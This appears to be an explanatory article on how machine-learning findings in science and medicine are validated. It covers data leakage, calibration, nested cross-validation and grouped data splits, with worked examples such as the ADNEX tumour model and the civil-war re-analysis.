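# Methodological safeguards for machine learning in scientific discovery and clinical decisions

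## How machine learning produces findings and guides care

Machine learning builds computer models from examples. A program adjusts a model until its outputs fit existing records, and people then apply the model to new cases or study it for what it may show about the world. Scientists use these models to predict the shapes of proteins, group galaxies and look for genes linked to disease. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. According to ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier.

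Machine-learning-based science is research that uses a model's performance or output as evidence for a claim about the world. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found three main uses for it: understanding a phenomenon by predicting it better, developing diagnostic tools, and finding out how predictable something is, such as a person's social outcomes. A result is valid if it supports the claim for the population and use specified in the claim. A result can be invalid even if the code runs without error and returns a high score.

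### From records to a claim

Before surgery, the ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps a surgeon choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. Its developers had data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. A team building such a model starts by collecting records, and its choice of records limits what it can claim. If every record comes from a woman awaiting surgery, the data do not cover women whose doctors left the tumour alone.

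The team next needs labels, the known answers that the model has to match. In this example, a label would be "benign" or "malignant", normally assigned by a pathologist who has examined the removed tissue. Labels often rest on judgement. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, consider this perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning, because specialists disagree with one another and a label from a single expert brings that expert's errors into the training data. The team then cleans the records by removing duplicates, reconciling units and deciding what to do about missing values. It also chooses the inputs, such as age, blood markers and measurements from an ultrasound scan.

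In training, an algorithm sets the model's internal numbers so that its predictions come close to the labels. The team chooses other settings, such as how complex the model may become, by trying several values and keeping the best.

Scoring a model on the records used to train it is a poor guide to its performance on new data, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among trauma patients from four real clinical measurements and ten columns of pure noise, fitting models to samples of between 200 and 10,000 people. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model built on all of the roughly 20,000 patients reached 0.815, while models built on small samples and scored on their own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

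Teams therefore hold some records back. With 1,000 patients, a team might train ten versions of a model on 600 of them (the training data), pick the best version on another 200 (the validation data), and score that version once on the last 200 (the test data). The term "validation" can be confusing because in machine learning, "validation data" usually means the records used for tuning, whereas medical statisticians use "validation" to mean evaluating a finished model.

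Cross-validation makes fuller use of the same 1,000 records. The team divides them into five folds of 200, trains on four folds, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots in the veins, explains that every modelling step, including the choice of inputs, has to be repeated within each round. Otherwise information from the held-back records reaches the model, which is one form of leakage. Collins and colleagues prefer this kind of repeated resampling to a single random split, which wastes data and which researchers can rerun until they get a result they like.

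Many scientific findings from machine learning come from interpreting a model rather than from its predictions. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, describe how researchers use models to learn which inputs matter most, which records form natural groups, and which patterns run through the whole dataset. Clustering of gene activity, for instance, revealed subtypes of breast cancer that changed how doctors diagnose and treat the disease. Such discoveries are harder to check than predictions. Researchers can compare a prediction that a tumour is malignant with the eventual diagnosis, but the data don't record the true number of subtypes. They therefore rely on indirect checks, such as whether the same groups reappear in another part of the data.

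### What the scores measure

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, on 894 women whose data had not been used to build it. They classified a woman as high risk if the model estimated a probability of 10% or more. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly classified the other 296 as low risk.

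| Measure | What it gives | ADNEX in 894 women |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant tumours that the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of benign tumours that the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are correct | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUC | Chance that a random malignant case gets a higher score than a random benign one | 0.91 |
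| Calibration, overall | Cancers observed for each cancer predicted | 1.23 |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. Checking calibration detects this kind of error. In these women, it showed that 23% more had cancer than the model's actual probabilities implied.

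Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on the threshold, and choosing it is a medical judgement. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is, and nearly half of these women had cancer. Suppose a clinic where only 10% of tumours were malignant used the same model. Among 1,000 women, it would flag about 95 of the 100 cancers and about 321 of the 900 benign tumours. The share of flagged tumours that were malignant would drop from 72% to 23%. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) contrasts this with the assumption that predictive values stay the same, which does not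 use the new prevalence. Cabitza and colleagues warn that none of these figures is stable when the mix of patients changes.

### Three claims that one score cannot carry

Readers may take a reported AUC of 0.91 to mean that the model predicts well in the data at hand, that it will predict well elsewhere, or that patients will be better off if doctors use it. Each claim needs its own evidence. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, divides this evidence into internal validation, external validation and impact assessment.

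Held-back records or cross-validation can support a claim about how well a model performs on the data at hand. Showing that it works elsewhere requires testing the finished model on people from other places or periods, and the results are often worse. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* cites heart-disease models that lost so much accuracy in a new population that using them would have been worse than not using them, and pneumonia detectors whose performance fell on chest X-rays from settings outside their training data. Even a successful external test does not show that a model will work everywhere. Collins and colleagues think it misleading to call a model "validated" merely because someone has done a validation study, since performance will differ between hospitals and over time.

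Of the claims made for a model, benefit to patients is the one its performance score supports least directly. Van Calster and colleagues reject outright the inference that a model with good AUC and calibration can therefore aid decisions about surgery. They recommend adding a measure such as net benefit, which credits correct flags and subtracts false ones, weighted by the harm that the threshold implies. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. Giving every woman the extensive operation without using a model gives a net benefit of 0.43. The gain is equivalent to about 14 extra correctly treated cancers per 1,000 women with no added needless surgery, which is useful but far less than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest. This gain is calculated, not observed in practice, and it assumes that surgeons follow the threshold and that the operation does what they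 expect.

Collins and colleagues count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 and more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive lung disease, but very few are in routine use. In *Improving Health Care with Clinical Prediction Models*, Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants (2026) attribute this partly to poor methods, but just as often to a failure to ask whether a model met any clinical need.

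### Degrees of automation

So far a person has taken each step, or at least watched it. Software now takes more and more of them.

| Form | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Turns given inputs into a prediction | Choose the question, data, inputs and test |
| Automated pipeline | Also cleans data, selects inputs and tunes the model | Set the goal and read the final score |
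| AI analyst | Writes and runs an analysis of a given dataset to answer a given question | Pose the question and judge the answer |
| Research agent | Carries a study from an idea or direction to a written paper | Set the direction and perhaps review the paper |
| Clinical alert or adviser | Gives a clinician a warning or recommendation during care | Decide whether to act |

The last row describes where the software is used, and the software itself may be quite simple. The Epic Sepsis Model is a fitted model that runs inside the patient record and warns hospital staff of a life-threatening response to infection.

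Usage varies at the upper end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any language-model system that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of research, a definition that also covers many AI analysts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades autonomy from 0, where software performs only the calculations someone requests, to 5, where it identifies important problems and pursues them without human intervention. King distinguishes autonomy from reliability, since a level 5 system may still produce trivial or incorrect work.

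*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces the single scale of autonomy with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who does the physical work, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The last question matters most for validity. A laboratory where robots do everything except make that final judgement may be safer to rely on than a simple script whose output goes straight into a paper.

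### Automation and the cost of checking

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper used to take expertise and long labour to write, which kept out a good deal of unreliable work. AI has removed much of the effort of writing, but a reviewer must still find each claim, locate its evidence, recover unstated assumptions and check that the evidence supports the claim. Every later reader who wants to be sure has to do the same.

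Cheap analysis also lets researchers run more analyses. In an experiment reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), one complete statistical analysis by an AI analyst cost at most US$5. A researcher could run a hundred analyses for $500 and report only the most attractive one, which Holtdirk and colleagues identify as a danger of the tools they tested.

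Fewer people now see the choices made during an analysis. King notes that an analysis can be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question, an error easily missed by someone who sees only the finished text. Outsiders often cannot reconstruct what happened. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

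An error in shared software also spreads. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system that writes its own analysis tools, checks each tool once and then keeps it for later studies. The system traces every number in a report to the run that produced it, but if a defective tool passes the check, its wrong numbers are just as traceable as correct ones. Similarly, a flawed model that a software vendor supplies to many hospitals spreads its errors to patient care across those hospitals.

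In hospitals, people may act on a model's output before anyone has checked it locally. Healthcare Dive, citing the federal survey, reported that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after installation. Nearly one in five therefore did no accuracy check of their own. ASTP adds that the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models was smaller than the share that evaluated any.

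Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, partly because careless or dishonest authors can go on using poor systems, and partly because automated checkers had so far caught too few serious errors in manuscripts to work as a filter. The second reason now looks weaker. Holtdirk and colleagues gave an AI analyst the data and central claim from published studies in psychology, economics and political science, and it reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies with usable results. An earlier project had needed 507 human analysts and several years to re-analyse 100 studies. However, reaching the same conclusion does not prove that the conclusion is correct. The AI's estimates of effect size tracked the published figures moderately well but those of independent human analysts hardly at all, which may mean that it stayed close to the original paper's approach to the data. Holtdirk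 and colleagues recommend using the AI for screening, followed by expert review.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, got similar results in medicine. Their agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims from 20 papers that used data from a US cancer registry. Problems with the data caused most of the failures, usually because the data were no longer available. They then used software to vary the papers' analytical choices, and it flagged 55 of 579 findings as ones that might not survive the changes. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and concluded that nine did not establish a consequential change and one needed further study.

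So automation makes claims easier to check as well as easier to produce, and only measurement can show which effect is larger in a given setting. The checkers need to be measured too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) urges auditors to include items known to be clean and to read every flag raised on them, accepting that the audit will take more work in return for less false assurance. The astrophysics team included such items. Its AI reviewer stopped 46 of the 47 defective tools that had passed the automatic checks (98% sensitivity), but it also rejected 40 of 69 sound ones (42% specificity). If one tool in twenty were defective, about 92% of that reviewer's rejections would be of sound tools.

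## Test information that leaks into the model

A reader who sees only the finished paper will usually miss leakage, because the mistake lies in the code or the data. In a typical case, a researcher uses the whole dataset to fill in missing values and select the most promising variables, and only then splits it into training and test records. The researcher reports in good faith that the model was not trained on the test records. But those records influenced the filled-in values and the choice of variables, so the test score overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

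Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three groups containing eight types.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation of training and test data | No test set | A team scores a model on the records that trained it |
| | Preprocessing on all the data | A team copies rare cases to balance the data and then splits it, so copies land on both sides |
| | Feature selection on all the data | A team uses every patient to pick the genes most linked to a disease, then cross-validates |
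| | Duplicates | The same record appears in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input that stands in for the outcome | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data that do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | A model of future events trains on later records and faces a test on earlier ones |
| | Dependence between training and test records | Tissue images from one patient appear on both sides |
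| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

Earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it also makes a model seem to perform better than it will on the population the claim covers. The remedy depends on the type of leakage. Reordering the code usually fixes poor separation between training and test data, but spotting an illegitimate input takes knowledge of the subject. If the test data do not match the claim, the team needs a different split or new data.

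### Feature selection on pure noise

Suppose a team measures 10,000 features in 100 patients, and each patient's outcome is a coin flip, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The team calculates how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, keeps the 20 strongest, and runs five-fold cross-validation on those 20.

In a sample of 100, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√99, or 0.10. A correlation stronger than 0.31 in either direction is about 3.1 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance roughly once in 500 tries. The team tested 10,000 features, so about 20 exceed that threshold by chance. Their correlations average about 0.33 in absolute value, which is strong enough that any one of them could look like a plausible biomarker.

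Next, the team puts all the features on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and codes the outcome as +1 or −1. A simple classifier reverses the sign of the features that correlate negatively with the outcome, adds up all 20 and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Among the held-out patients, each feature still averages about 0.33 in the direction of the correct outcome, because those patients' outcomes helped to select it. The total therefore averages 20 × 0.33 = 6.6 in that direction, with a standard deviation of √20 × √(1 − 0.33²), or about 4.2. It has the correct sign about 94% of the time, so the team would report a cross-validated accuracy of 94% even though the data are random numbers.

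To do this correctly, the team sets 20 patients aside at the start of each round, ranks all 10,000 features on the other 80 and keeps the best 20. These features look even stronger in the training data, with correlations of about 0.35 or more, because smaller samples produce larger chance correlations. But the held-out patients weren't used to choose the features, so the features have no predictive value for them. Accuracy returns to 50%, give or take about five points in a single run.

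Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, credits Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) with showing this bias in gene-expression data. Researchers still introduce it. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe a now-retracted study that used leakage-prone feature selection and claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* suggests that the same error affected a published model based on gene expression in mothers' blood. The paper's research team admits that it also made this error when trying to validate that model, and that a reviewer caught it.

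### Test sets that are missing, reused or duplicated

Sasse and colleagues give an extreme example of what can happen without a test set. A nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar record it has stored and copies its label. If the cases used to evaluate the model are already stored, it finds each one and scores 100%.

Even a test set kept separate from the training data loses its value if the team keeps consulting it. Neural networks train in many passes over the data, and some teams stop at the pass with the best test score. These teams are using the test set to choose the model, even though they never train on its records.

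How much leakage inflates the score depends on what leaks. Sharma compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis 600 times, using eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits.

| Error | Average change in AUC, in hundredths |
|---|---|
| Encoding categories by their outcomes before the split | +2.42 |
| Selecting features before the split, with 150 to 300 noise features added | +1.93 |
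| Copying a fifth of the test records into the training data | +1.52 |
| Scaling all the data together | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 |

Analysts often replace a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its records. The encoding error occurs when that average includes test records. If a postcode has only two records and one is in the test set, half of the average comes from the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Sharma used categories assigned at random, which carry no real information. The error still added 0.0587 to the AUC when each category held about two records, but only 0.0061 when each held fifty.

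The effect of duplicates also depends on the type of model. They added 2.55 hundredths for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can isolate small groups of records, but only 0.65 hundredths for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

These averages probably understate the danger in harder problems. Four of the eight datasets were so easy that a clean model scored above 0.98, which left little room for inflation. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC was 0.70, the encoding error added almost 0.10. The near-zero results also don't make it safe to scale or fill in data before splitting. Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that preprocessing can bias a score in either direction even when it doesn't use the outcome.

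Duplicates also occur in public datasets that many teams share. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 datasets found conflicting labels and leakage between training and test data. These flaws were serious enough to change which algorithm appeared best.

### Inputs that stand in for the outcome

Splitting the data correctly does not protect against an input that reveals the answer, because that input is in both the training and test sets. For example, a patient who takes blood-pressure drugs has almost certainly already been diagnosed with high blood pressure. A model that uses the prescription to predict the diagnosis will score very well in any cross-validation but will be useless for new patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Antibiotic orders can cause the same problem in models that predict sepsis.

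In chemistry, *When high accuracy misleads in literature-derived machine learning* examines a system for recommending solvents. Its inputs included the recovery rate and detection limit from past experiments, which a chemist learns only after trying the solvent. The earlier gains disappeared when those inputs were removed. The corrected system classified individual records slightly better but gave no stable improvement in its recommendations.

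Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the model is claimed to do. A model that predicts strokes could reasonably use blood-pressure prescriptions as an input, since a doctor would know about them at the time of the prediction. Software cannot determine legitimacy from the data alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to use their knowledge of the field to justify their inputs.

### How many papers leakage affects

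Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey drew on 22 reviews in 17 fields, which together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by its May 2024 update.

These totals do not show what share of all papers have leakage. The reviewers chose their own samples, and their results vary widely. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions, while another found them in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the total of about 650 is probably a vast underestimate. Most of the fields on the list are medical, and they suspect this is because medical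 researchers check one another's work more.

Publication in a prestigious journal offers little protection against leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage.

### The civil-war re-analysis

A count of affected papers doesn't show whether the errors changed any conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan tested this in research on predicting civil wars from conditions such as poverty and form of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, and several recent papers claimed that complex models such as random forests did far better.

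A systematic search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, wrongly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. Kaufman and colleagues included inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

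After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the complex model's advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The older logistic regression models did this well even though their designers had built them to explain past wars and hadn't tuned them for prediction. According to Princeton University's project page, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

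Three of the four papers made errors when filling in missing values. Some methods predict each missing value from the other columns, and if the outcome is one of those columns, the filled-in values carry information about it. Sharma measured almost no effect from this step, but replaced randomly deleted values with column medians, a simpler method that ignores the outcome.

In the civil-war papers, complex models also picked up the spurious patterns more readily than simple ones, so leakage produced a false ranking of the models as well as inflated scores. Complex models do not always benefit more from leakage, however. In Sharma's experiment, leaky feature selection helped logistic regression much more than random forests.

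The re-analysis also found that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty, a weakness unrelated to leakage. One reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

### Measurements from biomedicine

In medical data with some real signal, leakage usually adds far less than in the coin-flip example, but it can still mislead. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers for predicting mild cognitive impairment* compared blood and spinal-fluid tests for predicting which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. Selecting proteins on the full dataset raised one model's score from 0.737 to 0.773. This false gain of 0.036 was larger than the 0.03 that spinal-fluid markers appeared to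 add, and the study could not distinguish that 0.03 from zero.

The largest recent audit covers models that use the genes and proteins of tumour cells to predict how well a cancer drug will work on them. Asiaee and colleagues examined 32 published methods. The audit confirmed leakage in 23 of them (72%), according to a companion study from the same group, *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026). Other papers had cited those 23 more than 3,000 times. The errors included screening features against drug response before cross-validation and stopping training when the test score was best.

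Minddance Brief's *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of new research, reports the size of the effect across 265 drugs and 1,462 cell lines. Removing the leakage from feature screening raised the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and measurement) by 16.6%, so leakage had made the error look about 14% smaller than it was. Strauch and colleagues' new method reduced the error by an average of 5% in a leakage-free test, so a leaky method could easily appear to beat a better one.

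Leakage also changed the biological findings. The leaky models kept five times as many genes as the corrected ones, and for 36% of the drugs the two lists had no genes in common. These drugs are better evidence that many of the supposed biomarkers were noise than the average overlap of 0.18 that the digest also reports. Overlap here is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either, so if one list is five times as long as the other, it cannot exceed 0.2 even when the longer list contains all of the shorter one. Strauch and colleagues add that leakage inflated how often models seemed to rediscover a drug's known target.

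### Nested cross-validation

Strauch and colleagues started with 86,546 features. In every fold, they used only the training cells to drop features that barely varied, keep those that correlated with drug response, remove duplicates and scale the rest. This prevents the error in the coin-flip example, but choosing a model's settings can introduce a milder form of the same bias. They tried 72 combinations of settings for their new method and 12 for the standard one, kept whichever had the lowest cross-validated error, and reported the error on held-out folds. As they describe it, they used the same folds to choose the settings and to calculate the final scores. Part of the 5% improvement may therefore be luck, because trying more combinations gave the new method more chances to get a low error by chance.

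In the coin-flip data, this effect can add about nine points to a score. If 20 settings all produce random guesses for 100 patients, each will score 50%, give or take five points, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% if their errors are independent.

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by using separate patients to choose the settings and to score the result. With 100 patients, it works as follows:

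1. Divide the patients into five outer folds of 20 and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining 80 into four inner folds. For each candidate setting, train on three of these folds and score on the fourth, rotating until each has been the test fold once. Repeat every step that learns from the data, including filling gaps and selecting features, within each rotation.
3. Take the setting with the best average inner score and refit the whole procedure on all 80 patients.
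4. Score the resulting model once on the 20 patients set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

The average describes the procedure rather than any single model, because each outer round may select different settings and features. To get a model to use, the team runs the procedure once more on all 100 patients.

With 20 candidate settings, the inner rounds alone require 5 × 4 × 20, or 400, model fits. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, notes that nested scores also vary more from run to run than simple cross-validated scores. The bias that nesting removes is worst in samples in the low hundreds, which are common in scientific machine learning.

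Switching to nested cross-validation can make little difference to the estimated error. *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation* describes models that estimate a person's age from blood proteins. Their average error was 8.90 years under repeated cross-validation and 9.10 years under nested cross-validation, with proteins selected inside the folds in both cases.

Scientists often care more about the list of selected features than about the score. In the coin-flip example, the five outer rounds would produce mostly different lists, a warning that the selection is unreliable. Barnard's software tests for this before the inner rounds begin by repeating the selection on many random resamples of the training patients and keeping only the features selected in at least 70% of them. The inner scores are then somewhat too high, because the inner test patients helped to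 select the features, but these scores are used only to rank the settings, and the outer score remains unbiased.

### Software guards and model info sheets

RobustModelMaker builds the correct order of steps into its code, so users do not have to remember it. *bioLeak* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, also fits its preprocessing within training folds. Its case study predicts three-year survival from 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples and shows how to trace the source of an inflated score. The leaky and clean analyses differ in feature selection, splits and inputs, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference matters. The case study therefore adds two intermediate analyses, one isolating the effect of feature selection and the other that of the split.

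No such package can decide whether an input is legitimate or whether the test set suits the claim. For these judgements, Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, in which researchers answer 21 questions and publish the answers alongside the paper. The answers have to support three arguments:

- The test data did not interact with the training data at any stage of preprocessing, modelling or evaluation.
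- Every input is legitimate for the claim. One justification can cover a whole group of inputs, such as a person's location history.
- The test data come from the population that the claim is about.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most papers make none of these arguments in full, although many partly address the separation of training and test data by reporting a test score.

The evidence that info sheets work is thin. Kapoor and Narayanan applied them to the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error. But they designed the questions and already knew what was wrong with those papers, so the exercise does not show that an ordinary author or reviewer would notice the errors. They acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may give false reassurance, and that subtle leakage may pass unnoticed if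 neither the authors nor the reviewers know machine learning. Still, when researchers write down how they split the data, they give critics a specific statement to challenge.

### A clean test of the wrong population

A team can write error-free code and still test its model on the wrong cases. If a study of autism diagnosis excludes borderline children, nested cross-validation will measure performance accurately, but only on the easy cases. The study of age and blood proteins selected its features correctly, but its random splits did not separate laboratory batches, so its error of 9.10 years may not hold for samples from a new batch. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* argues that test data have to resemble the data on which the model will be used, so the right way to split the data depends on the intended use.

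Strauch and colleagues' method lost its advantage over the standard model when it was tested on a tissue missing from the training data. The method divides each prediction into a part shared by all tissues and a part specific to one tissue. In the main test, each tissue appeared in both the training and test folds, and the method beat the standard model for 245 of 265 drugs. The researchers then left all the skin-cancer cells out of the training data and used only the shared part to predict how those cells would respond to 11 drugs that act on a pathway important in melanoma. The method did worse than the standard model for 10 of the 11, with a median error 19% higher.

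## Splitting data to match how they were collected

Strauch and colleagues' skin-cancer test is an example of design-aware validation, in which researchers choose splits, units and tests to match how they collected the data and what their claim must generalise to.

The phrase has no agreed definition. Researchers call much the same practice participant-aware, subject-wise, site-aware, grouped or blocked validation, usually depending on what repeats in their data. *Cross-validation under data dependence* describes the methods as scattered across separate literatures and sorts 29 of them into four families: nine for independent records, eight for grouped data, eight for data ordered in time and four for data spread over space. Survey statisticians use a similar name, "design-based cross validation", for a different method that splits a survey sample into parts and reweights each part to represent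 the whole, as Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Survey Statistics* (2026) explains.

### From the claim to the split

Suppose a team has voice recordings from three clinics, several per person, and wants to detect Parkinson's disease. It could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim. Detecting the disease in new people is a different claim from tracking it in people already enrolled.
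2. Name the unit that will be new when someone uses the model. It might be a patient, a hospital, a laboratory batch, a year or a molecule. Here it is a patient.
3. Find every dependence in the data, meaning anything that makes two records more alike than two random ones. Recordings may share a person, a clinic, a microphone or a day.
4. Hold out whole units, so that all of one person's recordings fall in the same fold.
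5. Fit every step inside the training part, including scaling, feature selection and tuning. With nested cross-validation, the inner folds must also keep each person's recordings together, or the tuning will favour settings that recognise people.
6. Report results per unit, with the number of units and the spread between them. Two hundred recordings from 40 people are not 200 independent tests.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because some dependences are not obvious. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of eye scans. A patient's two eyes share anatomy and scanning conditions, so a model trained on the left eye has an advantage when tested on the right.

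The claim then determines the split.

| Claim: the model works... | What to hold out | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| For new patients at the same hospitals | All records from some patients | Other hospitals |
| At a new hospital | One hospital at a time (leave-one-site-out) | Hospitals unlike any in the data |
| On samples from a new laboratory run | Whole batches | Other laboratories and instruments |
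| In future years | The latest period, training only on earlier records | Later changes in patients or practice |
| In places nobody has sampled | Whole blocks of the map | Regions with different conditions |
| For new molecules | All records of some molecules and their close chemical relatives | Unfamiliar chemical families |

When data are split by time, the training labels should not depend on events in the test period. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the label of a patient admitted on 20 June depends on events up to 20 July. A test period starting on 1 July would overlap with the training labels, so the team should leave a gap of at least 30 days between the training and test periods. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, a model also cannot use measurements, treatment decisions or summaries from after the moment of prediction. In studies that follow patients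 over time, the team may have to split the data by both patient and period.

Splitting data into spatial blocks accounts for the resemblance between neighbouring places. If a team splits air-pollution readings at random, most test points will have a training point nearby, and the model can do well by copying that point's reading. Holding out whole squares of the map forces the model to predict readings farther from its training data. The squares need to be wider than the distance over which readings resemble one another.

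A stricter split does not always lower the score by much. In *Benchmarking Synolitic Graphs for Autism Classification from Multisite Resting-State fMRI*, Zaikin, Vlasenko and colleagues (2026) classified 871 people as autistic or not from brain scans made at 17 sites. Their best models averaged about 68% accuracy across the two groups in ordinary cross-validation and about 66% when each site in turn served as the test set. In the ovarian-cancer case study in *bioLeak*, predicting survival gave an AUC of 0.682 in a held-out study and 0.717 when samples from all 14 studies were mixed at random.

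The reason for a drop can also be unclear. In *Longitudinal pre-diagnostic blood samples predict osteoporosis risk*, Lassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used yearly blood samples from 78 Danish donors, half of whom were later diagnosed with osteoporosis. The AUC was 0.76 when they held out one matched pair of donors at a time and 0.70 when they held out one of seven laboratory batches. Lassen and colleagues attribute the decline to smaller training sets. Batch effects could also have contributed, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.76 (0.66 to 0.87) includes 0.70.

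### How a random split rewards recognising the patient

Much larger drops can occur when each person supplies many records. Suppose the Parkinson's team has five recordings from each of 40 people, 20 of whom have the disease. The recordings differ from person to person, as voices do, but contain no information about the disease. The team uses a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the most similar training recording.

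In a random five-fold split with five recordings per person, each of a person's other four recordings has about a one-in-five chance of landing in the same fold as a given test recording. All four land there only about (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%, of the time. For the other 99.8% of test recordings, the training data include another recording of the same person.

Say the model picks one of those recordings as the closest match 90% of the time. The copied label is then correct, because all of a person's recordings have the same diagnosis. In the other 10% of cases, the label comes from someone else and is correct about half the time. The measured accuracy is roughly 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 95%.

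With a grouped split, each test fold contains all the recordings from eight people, four with the disease and four without. The closest match to each test recording now comes from someone else, and accuracy falls to about 50%, the same as it would be for new patients.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found this pattern in real Parkinson's data. In voice recordings used to detect the disease, splitting by recording overstated the AUC by 0.11 to 0.20. In a second dataset, which tracked severity by remote monitoring, a model with modest accuracy under a random split did no better for new patients than predicting the average severity for everyone. That model relied mainly on age, which hardly changes between a person's recordings and can therefore identify the patient.

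The same problem may help explain why scores on one set of leukaemia cell images rose from modest in a 2019 competition to near-perfect in later papers. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that this is partly because the later studies put cells from the same patient in both the training and test data. Such cells share staining and imaging quirks unrelated to the disease.

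### Fear of reinjury after knee surgery

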